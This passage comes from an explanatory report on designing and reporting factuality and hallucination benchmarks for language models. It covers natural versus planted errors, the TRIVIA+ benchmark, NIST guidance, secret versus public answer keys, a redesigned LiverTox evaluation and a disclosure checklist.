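- errors that models made naturally, rather than errors someone planted
- test labels that people have verified
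- long source documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes
- both contradicted and unmentioned claims
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

The first property has the best evidence. HaluEval contains errors that a language model wrote on request, and a detector trained on it reached an F1 score of 99.6%. The same kind of detector reached only 66% to 69% on two sets with natural errors. Testing only on planted errors would therefore overstate how well such detectors catch natural ones.

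The researchers checked 23 existing benchmarks against their list of seven properties and found that none had them all. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has all seven, which is to be expected because they also wrote the list. It has 3,224 examples with source texts of up to 94,000 characters, and annotators labelled each example up to six times. The annotators distinguished claims that the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, which many tests don't do.

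The list omits an independent answer key. TRIVIA+ labels depend on the supplied text, and the paper argues that faithfulness covers factual errors "assuming accurate context". Checking answers against that same text can't test this assumption. The list also doesn't require a benchmark to name its models. Because of legal constraints, TRIVIA+ identifies one of its three models only as a commercial system from 2024 with more than 150 billion parameters. The team kept the questions where that model's wording differed most from the reference, so readers can't tell which developer's models the selection might penalise.

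### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, including staff at companies that buy them.

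Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, argues that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone is insufficient. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly on every run is easier to work with than one that averages 90% but changes its answers from day to day.

A second NIST document, AI 800-3, presents an approach that uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each question is. The approach treats the test questions as a sample from a larger group, so the margin of error reflects how the system might do on new questions. NIST demonstrates it on 22 models and three benchmarks. It would help with studies like the hepatitis C one, where 100 answers came from only 20 questions.

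Official guidance is less useful to teams that write their own tests. In July, an international network of AI institutes published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), that explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own evaluations and how to interpret the results. The problems with a 97% score on a self-built test usually arise at those two stages.

### Secrecy and openness

A published answer key can leak into training data and search results, but outsiders can't correct the mistakes in a secret one. Google could audit SimpleQA only because OpenAI had released the questions. Without that release, models would still be losing marks for disagreeing with SimpleQA's wrong answers.

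Splitting the test at random into public and private halves is a good compromise, because outsiders can use the public half to estimate the error rate in the private one. Suppose they check 200 public answers and find 6 wrong. The error rate in the private half is then probably between 1% and 6%. Readers can use that range to judge when a lead is too small to trust, though it doesn't identify the faulty questions. The estimate works only if the builders treated both halves alike, so they shouldn't correct the public half without checking the private one.

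Organisers can also let outside auditors read the private half under a confidentiality agreement, or publish each year's questions once a new set has replaced them. The second option keeps questions secret while secrecy is useful, but requires writing new ones every year. Bean and colleagues suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove a test from their training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't prevent search during the test.

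The organisers of public tests, like companies with private ones, sometimes withhold more than they need to. Half of the prompts in FACTS are public, but Chen and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that don't release labelled model responses.

### Redesigning the LiverTox evaluation

Rao and colleagues found no hallucinations when four models answered 25 questions from LiverTox. A stronger study would test separately whether the models report LiverTox correctly and whether their answers are true.

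| Choice | Original study | Redesigned study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25, on well-known drugs | 400 from clinical practice, with 100 for development and 300 for the test |
| Answer key | LiverTox | Drug labels, guidelines and clinical studies, with LiverTox only for its own scores |
| Baselines | GPT-4o without documents | The same model without documents, with the LiverTox entry in the prompt, and with web search |
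| Graders | The specialists who wrote the questions | Specialists with no other role in the study |
| Who runs the final test | The research team | An outside body, such as a society of liver specialists |

The questions would come from doctors and pharmacists who had recently needed an answer. The team would remove details that could identify patients but keep brand names, spelling mistakes and vague wording. It would draw a fixed number at random from each of four groups: common drugs, rarely used drugs, recently approved drugs and supplements. No drug would appear in both the development and test sets. The team would keep questions that LiverTox can't answer, so the study could report what share of real questions the source covers and whether the system declines to answer the rest.

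For each test question, two specialists would separately list what an answer must contain, should contain and must avoid. They would work without seeing LiverTox or any system's answer, and a third specialist would settle disagreements. For a question about long-term use of nitrofurantoin, for example, a required fact might be that the drug can cause chronic hepatitis. The specialists would draw on some of the same studies as LiverTox, so a mistake in the medical literature could still affect both LiverTox and their lists.

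Graders would see the answers in random order with citations removed, to hide which system wrote each one. Other staff would check the citations separately. Each claim would receive two verdicts:

| | True on outside evidence | False on outside evidence | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiverTox supports it | Correct and traceable | Error copied from LiverTox | Depends on LiverTox alone |
| LiverTox contradicts it | LiverTox may be out of date | Error by the system | Sources conflict |
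| LiverTox doesn't mention it | Correct, from elsewhere | Error by the system | Can't be judged |

The top row gives the share of claims that LiverTox supports, and the first column gives the share known to be true. GPT-4o's statement about nitrofurantoin and cirrhosis, which the original graders called fabricated, probably belongs in the bottom right cell.

Four settings and 300 questions produce 1,200 answers. If each answer contains eight claims and each claim takes four minutes to check, one specialist would need 640 hours. A faster plan is to have an LLM judge grade every answer and specialists grade only the answers to 75 randomly chosen questions, which would take each specialist 160 hours. The team would then correct the judge's scores separately for each setting.

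Before the test, the team would register one main comparison between its retrieval system and the same model with the LiverTox entry in the prompt. If exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. A tie would mean the benefit comes from LiverTox rather than from the team's software. If web search did equally well, a hospital might not need a special system. Afterwards, the outside body would publish half the test questions with all the answers and grades, and keep the other half for the next version.

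### A disclosure list

Canada's innovation department, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, sets out reporting principles meant to apply to developers, governments and independent researchers alike. For a factuality score, the following would fit on a page:

- What the score measures: truth, support from named documents, or both.
- How many questions there were, who wrote them, and whether the writers had seen the system's documents.
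- How many questions the team removed and why, including any removed because a particular model got them right.
- What share of the questions the grounding source can answer.
- Where the answer key and evidence came from, their dates, and how far they overlap with the grounding source.
- How many answers in the key someone rechecked, and how many were wrong.
- The exact version, prompt, settings, documents and tools for the system and for every baseline.
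- How much tuning the system and the baselines received, and whether anyone had seen the test questions or key while doing it.
- When the questions became public, and whether search logs show that a system found them.
- Who or what graded the answers, with what instructions, and how often people disagreed with the grades for each system.
- The number of right, wrong, unverifiable and declined answers, and for long answers the number of claims and how many required facts they covered.
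- The margin of error, the number of separate questions behind it, and how much scores varied between runs.
- Where to find the answer and grade for each question, or why they are private and who outside the team has checked them.
- Who paid for the test, who built it and who ran it.
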